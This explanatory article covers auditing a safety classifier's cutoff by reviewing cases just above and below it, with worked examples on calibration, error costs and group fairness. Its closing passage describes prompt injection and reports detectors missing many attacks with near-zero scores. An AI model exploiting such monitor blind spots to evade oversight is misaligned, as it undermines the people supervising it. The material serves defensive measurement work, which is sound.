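# Reviewing borderline cases near a classifier's cutoff to audit a safety threshold

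## What does it mean to review cases near a cutoff?

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely an item, such as a message to a chatbot or a comment on a website, is to be harmful. The operator picks a cutoff, and the system acts on every item that scores at or above it by blocking the message, hiding the comment or passing the item to a moderator. In a borderline review, people judge one sample of items that scored just above the cutoff and another from just below it, and the operator compares the two sets of verdicts to check the cutoff.

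The method appeals to operators because human judgment is expensive and harm is rare. Most items score far below any plausible cutoff, so a reviewer who read items at random would spend nearly the whole day reading harmless ones. A small change in the cutoff also affects only the items close to it.

### Scores, cutoffs and the four outcomes

The classifier outputs a number called the *score*, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. For example, OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment and violence, along with a yes-or-no flag.

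The *cutoff*, or threshold, is chosen separately from the classifier, and a single classifier can be used with several cutoffs. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that scores text from 0 to 100, with a cutoff of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. The model and its scores are the same under all three.

Each decision has one of four outcomes. Acting on a harmful item is a true positive, and acting on a harmless one is a *false positive*, or false alarm. Letting a harmless item through is a true negative, and letting a harmful one through is a *false negative*, or miss. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, where a false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder and a false negative is spam in the inbox.

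Imagine a service that handles 1,000,000 messages and acts on those that score 0.8 or more. In this example, we know whether each message is harmful, although nobody would know this in practice. The *harm rate* of a band of scores is the percentage of messages in that band that are harmful.

| Score | Messages | Harm rate | Harmful | Harmless | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 899,100 | lets through |
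| 0.2 to 0.7 | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 79,200 | lets through |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | lets through |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 3,000 | flags |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | flags |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.92% | 9,200 | 990,800 | 10,000 flags |

Of the 10,000 messages the system flags, 6,500 are harmful and 3,500 are false positives. Another 2,700 harmful messages score below 0.8 and get through. These counts give the usual performance measures, which differ mainly in their denominators.

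| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | 9,200 / 1,000,000 | 0.92% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 6,500 / 10,000 | 65% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the system flags | 6,500 / 9,200 | 70.7% |
| False negative rate | share of harmful items that the system misses (one minus recall) | 2,700 / 9,200 | 29.3% |
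| False positive rate | share of harmless items that the system flags | 3,500 / 990,800 | 0.35% |

The 3,500 harmless messages that the classifier flags are only 0.35% of all harmless messages, but they make up more than a third of its flags. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by more than a hundred to one, so even a tiny fraction of them is large compared with the number of true positives. Harmful content can be even rarer in practice. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%.

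Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is also misleading when the cases that should be flagged are rare. The invented service has an accuracy of 99.4%, but a service that flagged nothing would reach 99.1%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) built a crude keyword filter and ran it over 1.7 million real comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

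Wei and his co-authors define "false negative rate" differently from the table above, as the harmful share of the items that the system leaves up. In the invented service, their definition gives 2,700 out of 990,000, or 0.27%, while the table's definition gives 29.3%. An operator could truthfully publish either number as the false negative rate, although they differ by a factor of about a hundred.

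Raising the cutoff produces fewer flags, so there are fewer false positives but more false negatives. Lowering it does the reverse. As Google teaches it, improving precision therefore often worsens recall, and vice versa. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall, because a false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression and a false negative leaves discriminatory content up.

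Many developers set the cutoff at 0.5 out of habit, but a cutoff chosen by testing can be far from that. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, tried other values and found that two widely used *guard models* (language models trained to screen prompts and replies) did best at a cutoff of around 0.1. It measured performance by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. F1 fixes the relative importance of misses and false alarms, and an operator may weigh them differently, so 0.1 isn't a universal rule either.

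### Why the score does not settle the matter

A classifier's scores are *calibrated* when they match the actual harm rates, so that about 80% of the messages scoring 0.8 are harmful. If auditors knew the scores were calibrated, they wouldn't need to review any messages to learn the harm rate at the cutoff.

The scores in the invented example are not calibrated. If they were, 70% to 80% of the messages scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 would be harmful, but only 10% are. Between 0.8 and 0.9, 40% are harmful. Someone who read the scores as probabilities would expect at least 31,500 harmful messages, even using the lowest score in each band, but there are 9,200. The scores still rank the messages usefully, since the harm rate rises from each band to the next, and a cutoff depends only on that ranking. Because the scores are poorly calibrated, the operator has to review messages near the cutoff to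 find the harm rate there.

Real classifiers often have this defect. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. It grouped each model's predictions by confidence and measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct predictions. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*, and an error above 10% usually counts as poor. The best model for prompts averaged 14.4%, and the best for replies averaged 11.4%. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. The paper left out commercial moderation services on the grounds that their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

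Newer models vary more. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a guard model that answers with a bare label, and 1.5% after a one-number correction. For a guard model that reasons before it answers, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. Borderline review depends on graded scores. A classifier like this one has hardly any cases near the cutoff, wherever the operator sets it, and its errors are at the extremes too.

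A cutoff may also become wrong over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores.

### The review, step by step

Banks have a well-developed version of this procedure. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes how banks test the rules that raise alerts about possible money laundering. "Above-the-line" testing reviews transactions over the threshold to reduce useless alerts. "Below-the-line" testing looks for suspicious transactions that raised no alert. An analyst labels each sampled transaction as interesting or not, the bank uses the labels to count true and false positives and negatives, and it then keeps the threshold or tries another. The same steps work for a safety classifier.

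The operator first chooses the *borderline band*, the range of scores on either side of the cutoff from which to draw cases. For the invented service, that could be 0.7 to 0.9. Vis considers sampling below a threshold either from everything beneath it or only from a bucket of values beneath it. A borderline review samples from a bucket on each side. Vis notes that precision requires a sample only from above the threshold, while recall requires samples from both sides. Each sample must be drawn from the full range of scores on its side, so verdicts from a narrow band give only the harm rates in that band.

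The operator then draws a sample from each side of the band. Every message on a given side should have the same chance of selection, so reviewers should not pick the cases that look interesting. Suppose the operator draws 200 of the 10,000 messages that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and 200 of the 5,000 that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The two totals are worth recording along with the sample sizes, because the samples can't be combined correctly later without the totals.

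Before anyone judges the messages, the operator should hide the scores. The simplest way is to shuffle both samples together and remove any sign of what the system did with each message. Otherwise the classifier's scores influence the verdicts that are supposed to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strong this kind of influence can be. They asked 410 annotators to assign themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations, some unaided and some with a language model's suggested labels on the screen. Majorities of unaided annotators agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. Among annotators who could see the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%. The same GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.79 when graded against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions, but 0.47 against the unaided labels.

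*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weaker effect when annotators corrected labels that a model had already placed on tables of emissions data. They had only a slight tendency to leave errors uncorrected, and it was stronger among people who viewed AI favourably. That task was fairly objective. Deciding whether a borderline message counts as harassment is more like naming the themes of a conversation, so the larger effect is probably the better guide. However, a visible score is a vaguer hint than a suggested label, and nobody in these two experiments saw a score.

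Medical researchers have long treated this problem as a standard hazard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, asks researchers to report whether the people who established the true diagnosis knew the test result. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explain that knowing the result can influence a subjective judgment and make the test look more accurate than it is.

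Reviewers now judge each message against the written policy. The operator then restores the scores and compares the results from just below the cutoff with those from just above it. In the invented service, reviewers should find about 20 of the 200 messages from below the cutoff harmful, and about 80 of the 200 from above it. The operator learns that the harm rate is roughly 10% just below the cutoff and 40% just above it, which could not be determined from the uncalibrated scores alone.

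Whether to keep or move the cutoff depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and counting verdicts can't determine that. The operator should therefore choose the decision rule before seeing the verdicts. Vis has the bank set in advance a limit on the share of suspicious transactions below the threshold and a level of statistical confidence, then test other thresholds until one meets the limit at that confidence level. The medical checklist has a similar safeguard, under which researchers should distinguish cutoffs they specified beforehand from those they found by exploring the data. If the cutoff moves, the operator repeats the review around the new one.

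### Correcting, training and measuring

Organisations have people look at borderline cases for three different reasons, and a sample that suits one of them can be useless for another.

The aim of review is often to correct individual decisions. OpenAI suggests that developers use its scores to route content to human-review queues, where a moderator can overrule the classifier. A good queue holds the cases where a second look is most likely to change the outcome or where a mistake would do the most damage. Showing the moderator the score may be sensible here, since the goal is to make the right decision about each message.

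Developers also collect borderline cases to train the next version of the classifier. Markov and colleagues selected some production data for labelling at random, some from above a score threshold, and some by uncertainty sampling, which means choosing the items the classifier is least sure about (in their case, those scoring closest to 0.5). Their selection methods captured up to 22 times as many undesired examples of rare kinds. This is excellent for training, but it means the share of harmful items in the selected data does not reflect their share in live traffic.

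The purpose of a borderline review here is measurement. Reviewers need to select cases at random with known probabilities, judge them without seeing the scores, and record a verdict on every case drawn, including the dull ones. They also need to state what they are measuring. For example, Markov and his co-authors used model scores to help pick cases for regular audits that tested annotators. For each category, they drew ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%, then compared the annotators' labels with those of in-house auditors.

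The purposes of a review are easiest to confuse when a company reuses decisions its moderators have already made. Moderation API, a vendor of moderation software, suggests thresholds to its customers by comparing the scores of items their moderators allowed with those of items they rejected, and advises waiting until the team has resolved a few hundred items. This takes little work and may well bring the software's decisions closer to the moderators'. But it is weak evidence about error rates, because each item reached a moderator through some rule or complaint, so the data leave out violations that the classifier missed and nobody queued for review.

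## What can borderline cases show about where the cutoff should be?

The best argument for reviewing borderline cases is that a small change in the cutoff affects only nearby items, so an operator can judge the change from those items alone. If the operator of the invented service lowers the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7, the system starts flagging the 10,000 messages that score between those values. The 1,700 harmful messages that score below 0.7 get through either way, so they don't affect the choice. The operator needs to know only how many of the 10,000 are harmful, which a borderline review estimates.

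In the example, lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7 catches 1,000 more harmful messages but adds 9,000 false positives, or nine per extra catch. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 3,000 false positives but adds 2,000 misses, or 1.5 fewer false positives per extra miss. Of these three cutoffs, someone who thinks a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false positive should prefer 0.7, someone who thinks it is less than 1.5 times as bad should prefer 0.9, and anyone in between should prefer 0.8.

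### The harm rate at the best cutoff

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let C_FP be the cost of one false positive and C_FN the cost of one miss, in any unit. With the cutoff at *t*, the total cost of the system's errors is

cost(*t*) = C_FP × FP(*t*) + C_FN × FN(*t*)

where FP(*t*) is the number of harmless items that score *t* or more and FN(*t*) is the number of harmful items that score less than *t*. Now suppose the operator raises the cutoff by a tiny amount. The system lets through a few items that it used to flag. If *h*(*t*) is the harm rate at score *t*, then a share *h*(*t*) of those items become misses, and the remaining 1 − *h*(*t*) stop being false positives. Writing *n*(*t*) for the density of items at that score, the rate at which the cost changes is

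d cost / d*t* = *n*(*t*) × [C_FN × *h*(*t*) − C_FP × (1 − *h*(*t*))]

At the cheapest cutoff this rate is zero. The number of items drops out of the equation, which leaves

*h*(*t*) = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the best cutoff is the score at which 1 in 5 items is harmful. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) derives this rule for Facebook's systems and illustrates it with a doctor who can sort patients into groups with a 10%, 16%, 25% or 50% chance of cancer. The doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. Treating all eight patients in the 25% group would mean six needless courses of chemotherapy. Treating none of them would miss two cancers, which is as bad as eight needless courses. The doctor should therefore treat this group and the 50% group, but not the other two.

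The rule includes neither the prevalence of harm nor the shape of the score distribution. An operator can apply it without knowing the total number of harmful items, so a sample from near the cutoff can be enough.

The rule requires the harm rate to rise with the score. Raising the cutoff saves money where the harm rate is below the target and wastes money where it is above. If the harm rate rises steadily, it crosses the target once, at the cutoff with the lowest cost. If it rises, dips and rises again, it can cross the target several times, and at one of those crossings the cost is at a local peak. Finding more harm just below the cutoff than just above it would be a sign of this problem, and moving the cutoff would be the wrong fix.

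The rule also holds only if all misses are equally bad, all false positives are equally bad, and the verdicts are correct. If reviewers call too many harmless messages harmful, the operator will set the cutoff too low.

### The values implied by a cutoff

An operator can also start from the present cutoff and work out what relative weighting of misses and false positives would justify it. If the harm rate at the cutoff is *h*, the cutoff is the best one if a miss is considered (1 − *h*) / *h* times as bad as a false positive. That ratio is also the number of false positives added by catching one more harmful item.

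| Harm rate at the cutoff | False positives per extra catch, and implied badness of a miss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 91% | 0.1 |

Medical researchers use this conversion routinely. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) examines thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. These imply that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

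The last row of the table is closer to content moderation. Bakalar and colleagues imagine a platform that regards wrongly filtering a post as ten times as bad as letting a spam post through. Such a platform should filter only where at least 91% of posts are spam.

Bakalar and colleagues point out that many systems arrive at their decisions through "heuristics, inertia, and—potentially—mistakes", so their operators may never have stated how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Reviewing borderline cases shows roughly what ratio their cutoff implies, which they can then debate. In the invented service, the harm rate is 10% just below the cutoff and 40% just above it, so the company behaves as if a miss were between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a false positive. If its managers say that a miss is really 50 times as bad, the cutoff is far too high, because it should be at the score where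 about 2% of messages are harmful.

The implied ratio doesn't show what anyone intended, though. A company might have chosen 0.8 because its moderators could handle only 10,000 flags, in which case the ratio reflects its staffing budget. People may also disagree about the right ratio. In the spam example, a false positive mainly harms the person who wrote the post, while a miss harms the people who read it. Writers would therefore want far less filtering than readers, and somebody has to decide whose harm counts for more.

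### Why averages mislead

The invented service's precision of 65% amounts to about half a false positive per catch, but lowering the cutoff to make the next thousand catches would add nine false positives for each one. An operator who looked only at the precision might lower the cutoff expecting far fewer. The average is low because it includes the 5,000 messages that scored above 0.9, nearly all of them harmful, which the system would flag under any of the cutoffs being considered.

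Economists faced this problem when studying discrimination. Researchers who suspected banks of racial bias usually compared how often black and white applicants with similar finances got mortgages. In his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), Gary Becker argued that they should instead compare how profitable the loans were, a comparison known as the *outcome test*. A biased bank accepts marginally profitable white applicants whom it would reject if they were black, so it should earn more on the loans it makes to black customers.

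Becker's reasoning is about applicants who only just qualify for a loan, but the data usually give the average outcome for everyone who got one. Ayres (2002) discusses this problem, called *infra-marginality*, in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*. For example, a lower average success rate for searches of minority drivers doesn't prove that the police applied a lower threshold to them.

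*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, so the outcome test suggests bias against black drivers where there is none.

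The error can also hide bias. In Raleigh, North Carolina, police searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. By the outcome test, police treated white drivers more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate the search thresholds and got 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests that police treated black drivers more harshly. They concede that it is hard to know for sure which method is right about Raleigh. Nobody recorded how suspicious each officer was of each driver, so the researchers had to infer the thresholds from search and success rates, using assumptions.

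A safety classifier records a score for every item, so an auditor can easily pull out the marginal cases, those that scored close to the cutoff, and have people read them.

The outcomes of marginal cases can mislead when the decision-maker weighs factors the auditor can't see. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows this for bail judges, who may consider a defendant's job or family as well as the risk of misconduct. The outcome test can then make an unbiased judge appear biased, or the reverse. The test is valid if the judge follows a cutoff rule that doesn't vary with the unseen factors, as a classifier with a single cutoff does by construction. Many real systems use more than one rule, and an operator that exempts trusted accounts or applies a lower cutoff to repeat offenders should review the messages under each rule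 separately.

Outside auditors often can't get the scores. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a partial substitute that compares how often the system acts on each group and how often it is right to do so. In moderation, a group faces a stricter standard if the system flags its messages more often and those flags are correct less often. Gaebler and Goel prove that this conclusion holds if the group's share of items either only rises or only falls as the probability of harm rises. The condition can fail when harmful and harmless items are easier to tell apart in one group than in another. Simoiu and colleagues construct such a case, in which both comparisons point in the wrong direction. Since classifiers often work better in some languages than in others, reviewing cases at the cutoff is the safer test for anyone who has the scores.

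### Groups with different harm rates at the same score

A single cutoff treats two groups alike only if the same score means the same harm rate in both. Suppose 4,000 of the invented service's 5,000 messages scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 are in English and 1,000 are in Tagalog. Reviewers find that 45% of the English messages are harmful but only 20% of the Tagalog ones. The overall harm rate is still 40%, but the system makes 1.2 false positives for each harmful message it catches in English and 4 in Tagalog. In effect, the cutoff treats silencing a harmless Tagalog speaker as less than a third as bad as silencing a harmless English speaker.

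*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures unfairness as the difference in outcomes between groups at a given score, and averages that difference over all scores to get a single measure for the whole system. A borderline review that compares groups measures the difference at the cutoff, the score that determines whether the system acts.

In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) ran this kind of check on an old version of LinkedIn's system for notifying members of new job postings. The system predicted whether a member would apply and attract a recruiter's attention, and sent a notification if the score exceeded a cutoff that was the same for everyone. They divided the notified members into ten groups by score and looked at the group just above the cutoff. Men in that group had better outcomes than women with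 similar scores, so the scores were too low for men relative to women. In a simulation that corrected the scores and kept the number of notifications fixed, more notifications went to men and the total outcome rose by almost 1%. Yu and Saint-Jacques could look only above the cutoff, because nobody knows what members would have done with a notification they never received. Moderators can check both sides of a cutoff, because they can read a message whether or not the system flagged it.

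Bakalar and colleagues recommend that the harm rate at the cutoff be equal across groups whenever errors are equally serious for each. They have two good arguments against the popular alternative of equalising error rates. First, error rates depend on easy cases. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" will have a low false positive rate however harshly the system treats its borderline posts. Second, people could game the measure. Bad actors in one group could post masses of obvious harassment that the system is sure to catch, which would lower the group's false negative rate and force the operator to be more lenient with the rest of its posts. Their cancer example shows a similar problem without bad actors. The cheapest treatment rule is the same for men and women, but it misses 43% of the men's cancers and 22% of the women's, only because the patients are spread differently across the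 risk groups.

Safety classifiers seem to treat language communities differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested a multilingual toxicity classifier at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Depending on the language, the classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of harmless test cases and missed between 19% and 54% of implicit hate. Its calibration in each language determined which error was more common. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined filters for image generators across five dialects of English and found one that over-blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English by 28 percentage points. These error rates cover whole test sets, so they are a reason to compare groups at the cutoff but can't replace that comparison.

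An operator who finds a gap can give each group its own cutoff or correct the scores. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a tool that Meta uses on hundreds of models to make scores match actual rates within many overlapping groups. In live trials, the tool significantly beat a standard correction on 24 of 27 models. Neither remedy helps much if the classifier barely separates harmful from harmless content. The toxicity classifier in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, for example, was not far above chance in any language.

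*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a philosophical objection to the common claim that calibration within groups makes a score "mean the same thing" for everybody: each person belongs to many groups. For example, English and Tagalog messages might have equal harm rates at the cutoff even though teenagers' and adults' messages in Tagalog have different rates. The objection is sound, so an operator can use a review to show that the cutoff works alike for the groups it compared, but not that the cutoff is fair to each individual.

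### How wide the band should be

A wide band supplies plenty of cases but includes items that have little to do with the cutoff. If the operator of the invented service sampled everything from 0.2 to 0.8, only 2% of the messages would be harmful, and lowering the cutoff would appear to add 49 false positives for each extra harmful message caught. The first step down, to 0.7, would actually add nine for each one caught.

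Bakalar and colleagues identify a bias that affects samples from even modest bands around the cutoff. Harm is rare, so lower scores are usually more common than higher ones, and most of the sample comes from the band's lower end. Of the 15,000 messages that scored between 0.7 and 0.9, 20% are harmful, but two-thirds of the 15,000 scored below the 0.8 cutoff. The harm rate is 10% below the cutoff and 40% above it. The midpoint of those rates, 25%, is probably a better estimate of the harm rate at 0.8 itself.

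A narrow band avoids these problems but can contain too few cases. If scores are spread evenly within each row of the table, about 1,000 messages fall between 0.79 and 0.8 and about 500 between 0.8 and 0.81, which is enough to sample 200 from each side. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would have about ten messages below the cutoff and five above it. Comparing groups makes the shortage worse, since perhaps 100 of the 500 messages would be in Tagalog.

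Facebook's team handled this by taking a fairly wide band and giving more weight to the cases near its centre. They fit a straight line to the verdicts, with harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, and read off its height at the cutoff. A case at distance *x* from the cutoff, in a band that extends a distance *d* on each side, gets the weight

(1 − (*x*/*d*)³)³

A case at the cutoff has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge of the band has 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way has 0.02. Yu and Saint-Jacques also adjusted for score within their band, so that a difference between men and women couldn't arise just because one group's scores were bunched at the top. Both methods assume that the harm rate follows a roughly straight line inside the band, which is more plausible when the band is narrow.

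How much this matters depends on the decision. An operator deciding whether to move the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7 needs the average harm rate for messages scoring between the two, because only those messages would be treated differently. A plain random sample of them is enough to estimate that rate. The weighted line is for an operator who has no particular change in mind and wants to know whether 0.8 is right.

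### When some harms are worse than others

A crude insult and a credible threat of violence can get the same score, but an operator who counts each as one miss ignores how much more harmful the threat is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that screens credit card payments. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank 20 dollars in annoyance, refusing a fraudster is worth 20 dollars, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the right cutoff on the probability of fraud depends on the size of the payment. The bank should refuse a 10-dollar payment only if the probability is above about 40%, but it should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment if the probability is above about 4%.

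The usual reply is to weight misses by severity. Reviewers record whether each message is harmful and, if so, how serious it is, and the operator replaces C_FN in the rule with the average severity of the misses at that score. Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages between 0.7 and 0.8 consist of 950 insults and 50 threats, and the operator considers missing an insult as bad as 3 false positives and missing a threat as bad as 200. If all 1,000 were insults, catching them would be worth 3,000 false positives, far fewer than the 9,000 it would cause. With the threats included, catching them is worth 12,850, so the operator should lower the cutoff.

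This reply works in principle, but the answer then depends on very few cases. A sample of 200 messages from that band would contain about 20 harmful ones, including only one threat on average. The operator would keep the cutoff at 0.8 if the sample included no threats and lower it if the sample included one. Where the classifier scores each kind of harm separately, as OpenAI's does, separate cutoffs are often more practical, because the harm done by a miss varies less within a category such as threats than across everything a platform forbids.

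## Why do borderline cases not give the overall error rates?

The verdicts from a borderline review can't be used directly to work out how often the system is wrong overall. Suppose reviewers at the invented service judge 100 messages that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, which the system let through, and 100 that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, which it flagged. They find 10 harmful messages in the first sample and 40 in the second. The 200 verdicts include 40 true positives, 60 false positives, 10 misses and 90 true negatives. Putting these counts into the usual formulas gives three wrong answers for the system as a whole.

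| Measure | Calculation from the sample | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 60 / (60 + 90) | 40% | 0.35% |
| False negative rate | 10 / (10 + 40) | 20% | 29.3% |
| Precision | 40 / 100 | 40% | 65% |

The system flags about one in 280 harmless messages overall, but two in five in the borderline sample. It also misses more harm than the sample suggests. An operator who took the sample's rates as the overall rates would probably raise the cutoff.

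The overall error rates depend on messages outside the band, which the reviewers had no chance of drawing. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the system flags, but 99% of harmless messages scored outside the band. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, but the sample omits the 5,000 flagged messages that scored above 0.9, most of which are harmful. For the false negative rate, the sample omits 4,500 harmful messages that the system caught easily, which makes the rate look too high, and 1,700 that it missed by a wide margin, which makes the rate look too low. An auditor who sees only the band can't tell which of these two omissions has the larger effect.

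Weighting the verdicts by the size of each group doesn't give the service's overall error rates. The lower half of the band has twice as many messages as the upper half, and weighting for this gives a false positive rate of 25%, a false negative rate of 33% and a precision of 40%. These figures are accurate only for messages in the band. Weighting can correct for uneven sampling only if every message had some chance of being selected, and messages outside the band had none.

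### Misses outside the band

The band contains 3,000 of the service's 3,500 false positives (86%) but only 1,000 of its 2,700 misses (37%). False positives can occur only among the 10,000 flagged messages, half of which are in the band, while misses can occur anywhere among the 990,000 messages that the system let through. Only one in a thousand messages scoring below 0.2 is harmful, but there are 900,000 of them, so they contain 900 misses. That is nearly as many as in the row just below the cutoff, where the harm rate is a hundred times higher.

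False positives are therefore fairly easy to measure. Even if all 10,000 flags were wrong, the false positive rate would be only about 1%, and reviewers can estimate the precision by reading a random sample of the flags. The false negative rate depends on the harm rate among the lowest-scoring messages, which is so low that reviewers would struggle to notice a change in it. The next table varies that harm rate and holds everything else constant.

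| Harm rate for scores of 0 to 0.2 | Misses in that range | All misses | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,800 | 21.7% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 2,700 | 29.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 10,800 | 62.4% |

A borderline review would give the same results in all three cases. Those results would lead to the same advice about a small change in the cutoff, and that advice would be correct in each case.

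Misses far from the cutoff don't always mean the classifier is defective. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) points out that a model should make some errors at every confidence level below 100%. If the classifier gave each of the 900,000 messages a score of 0.001, and one in a thousand was harmful, the scores would be perfectly calibrated and the system would still miss 900 harmful messages. The paper therefore compares the number of confident errors with the number expected from the model's confidence. An excess suggests a weakness in the model, but the operator has to count all the misses to know how much harm gets through.

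### How classifiers become confidently wrong

A *confident error* is a misclassified item whose score is far from the cutoff. Researchers have studied such errors for years as "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes them from "known unknowns", which are errors a model makes with low confidence, and traces many unknown unknowns to gaps in the training data. In the paper's example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour separates the training pictures perfectly, so the model may rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat. A safety classifier could fail in the same way on a slur coined after its training.

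Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, looked for such errors in two classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. They criticised the usual practice of having people label the cases a model is least sure about, because it means looking "exactly where we don't want to look". Instead, they paid online workers to find pages that would fool the classifiers. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, with the highest payments for the errors a classifier had made most confidently. Trusted judges checked the submissions.

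For comparison, student interns reviewed pages drawn at random in equal numbers from each range of scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages they checked for hate speech, while 27% of the workers' submissions were errors. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The workers were looking for failures, so these percentages are not the classifiers' error rates. More importantly, a quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that a classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors the interns found were near the decision boundary. Models trained on one set of errors were also of little use on the other, so the two searches seem to have found different weaknesses.

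Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method groups similar items that were classified confidently and asks a person to check one from each group. It then draws more items from the groups where the person finds errors, while occasionally trying the others. This works only if the errors cluster together and the available data can distinguish those clusters. If the errors are scattered, no method of this kind can do better than a blind search.

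### Overconfidence in recent safety classifiers

Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that guard models were overconfident, and later studies show how much error can lie far from the cutoff. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety tests, roughly half of them harmful. All six models were overconfident. Hu then calculated the effect of having people review the half of the items about which each model was least confident, which amounts to a wide borderline band.

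In the half where the models were most confident, the error rate was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Nearly two-fifths of OLMo's errors were in that half, so reviewing only the less confident half would have missed them. The models in this test are small and well behind the best current ones, and live traffic contains far less harmful content, so operators shouldn't assume these percentages apply to other systems.

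Correcting the scores wouldn't bring the errors closer to the cutoff. Hu applied temperature scaling, a standard one-number correction that makes all of a model's confidence levels less extreme but keeps them in the same order. It cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But because the order didn't change, the same items would have gone to human reviewers, and the same errors would have remained.

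A classifier can also perform well at its cutoff but make many confident errors elsewhere. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models were wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best models at separating safe from unsafe text, but their confidence was less reliable than a weaker-scoring rival's, and Qwen3Guard made overconfident errors at a substantially higher rate than the paper's own model. Small changes in wording can also change a score. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models scored sentences with the same meaning differently, and that smaller models were less consistent.

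The most direct evidence about misses comes from detectors of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in a document or message to divert a language model from its task. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three of these detectors, setting each cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The missed attacks had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007.

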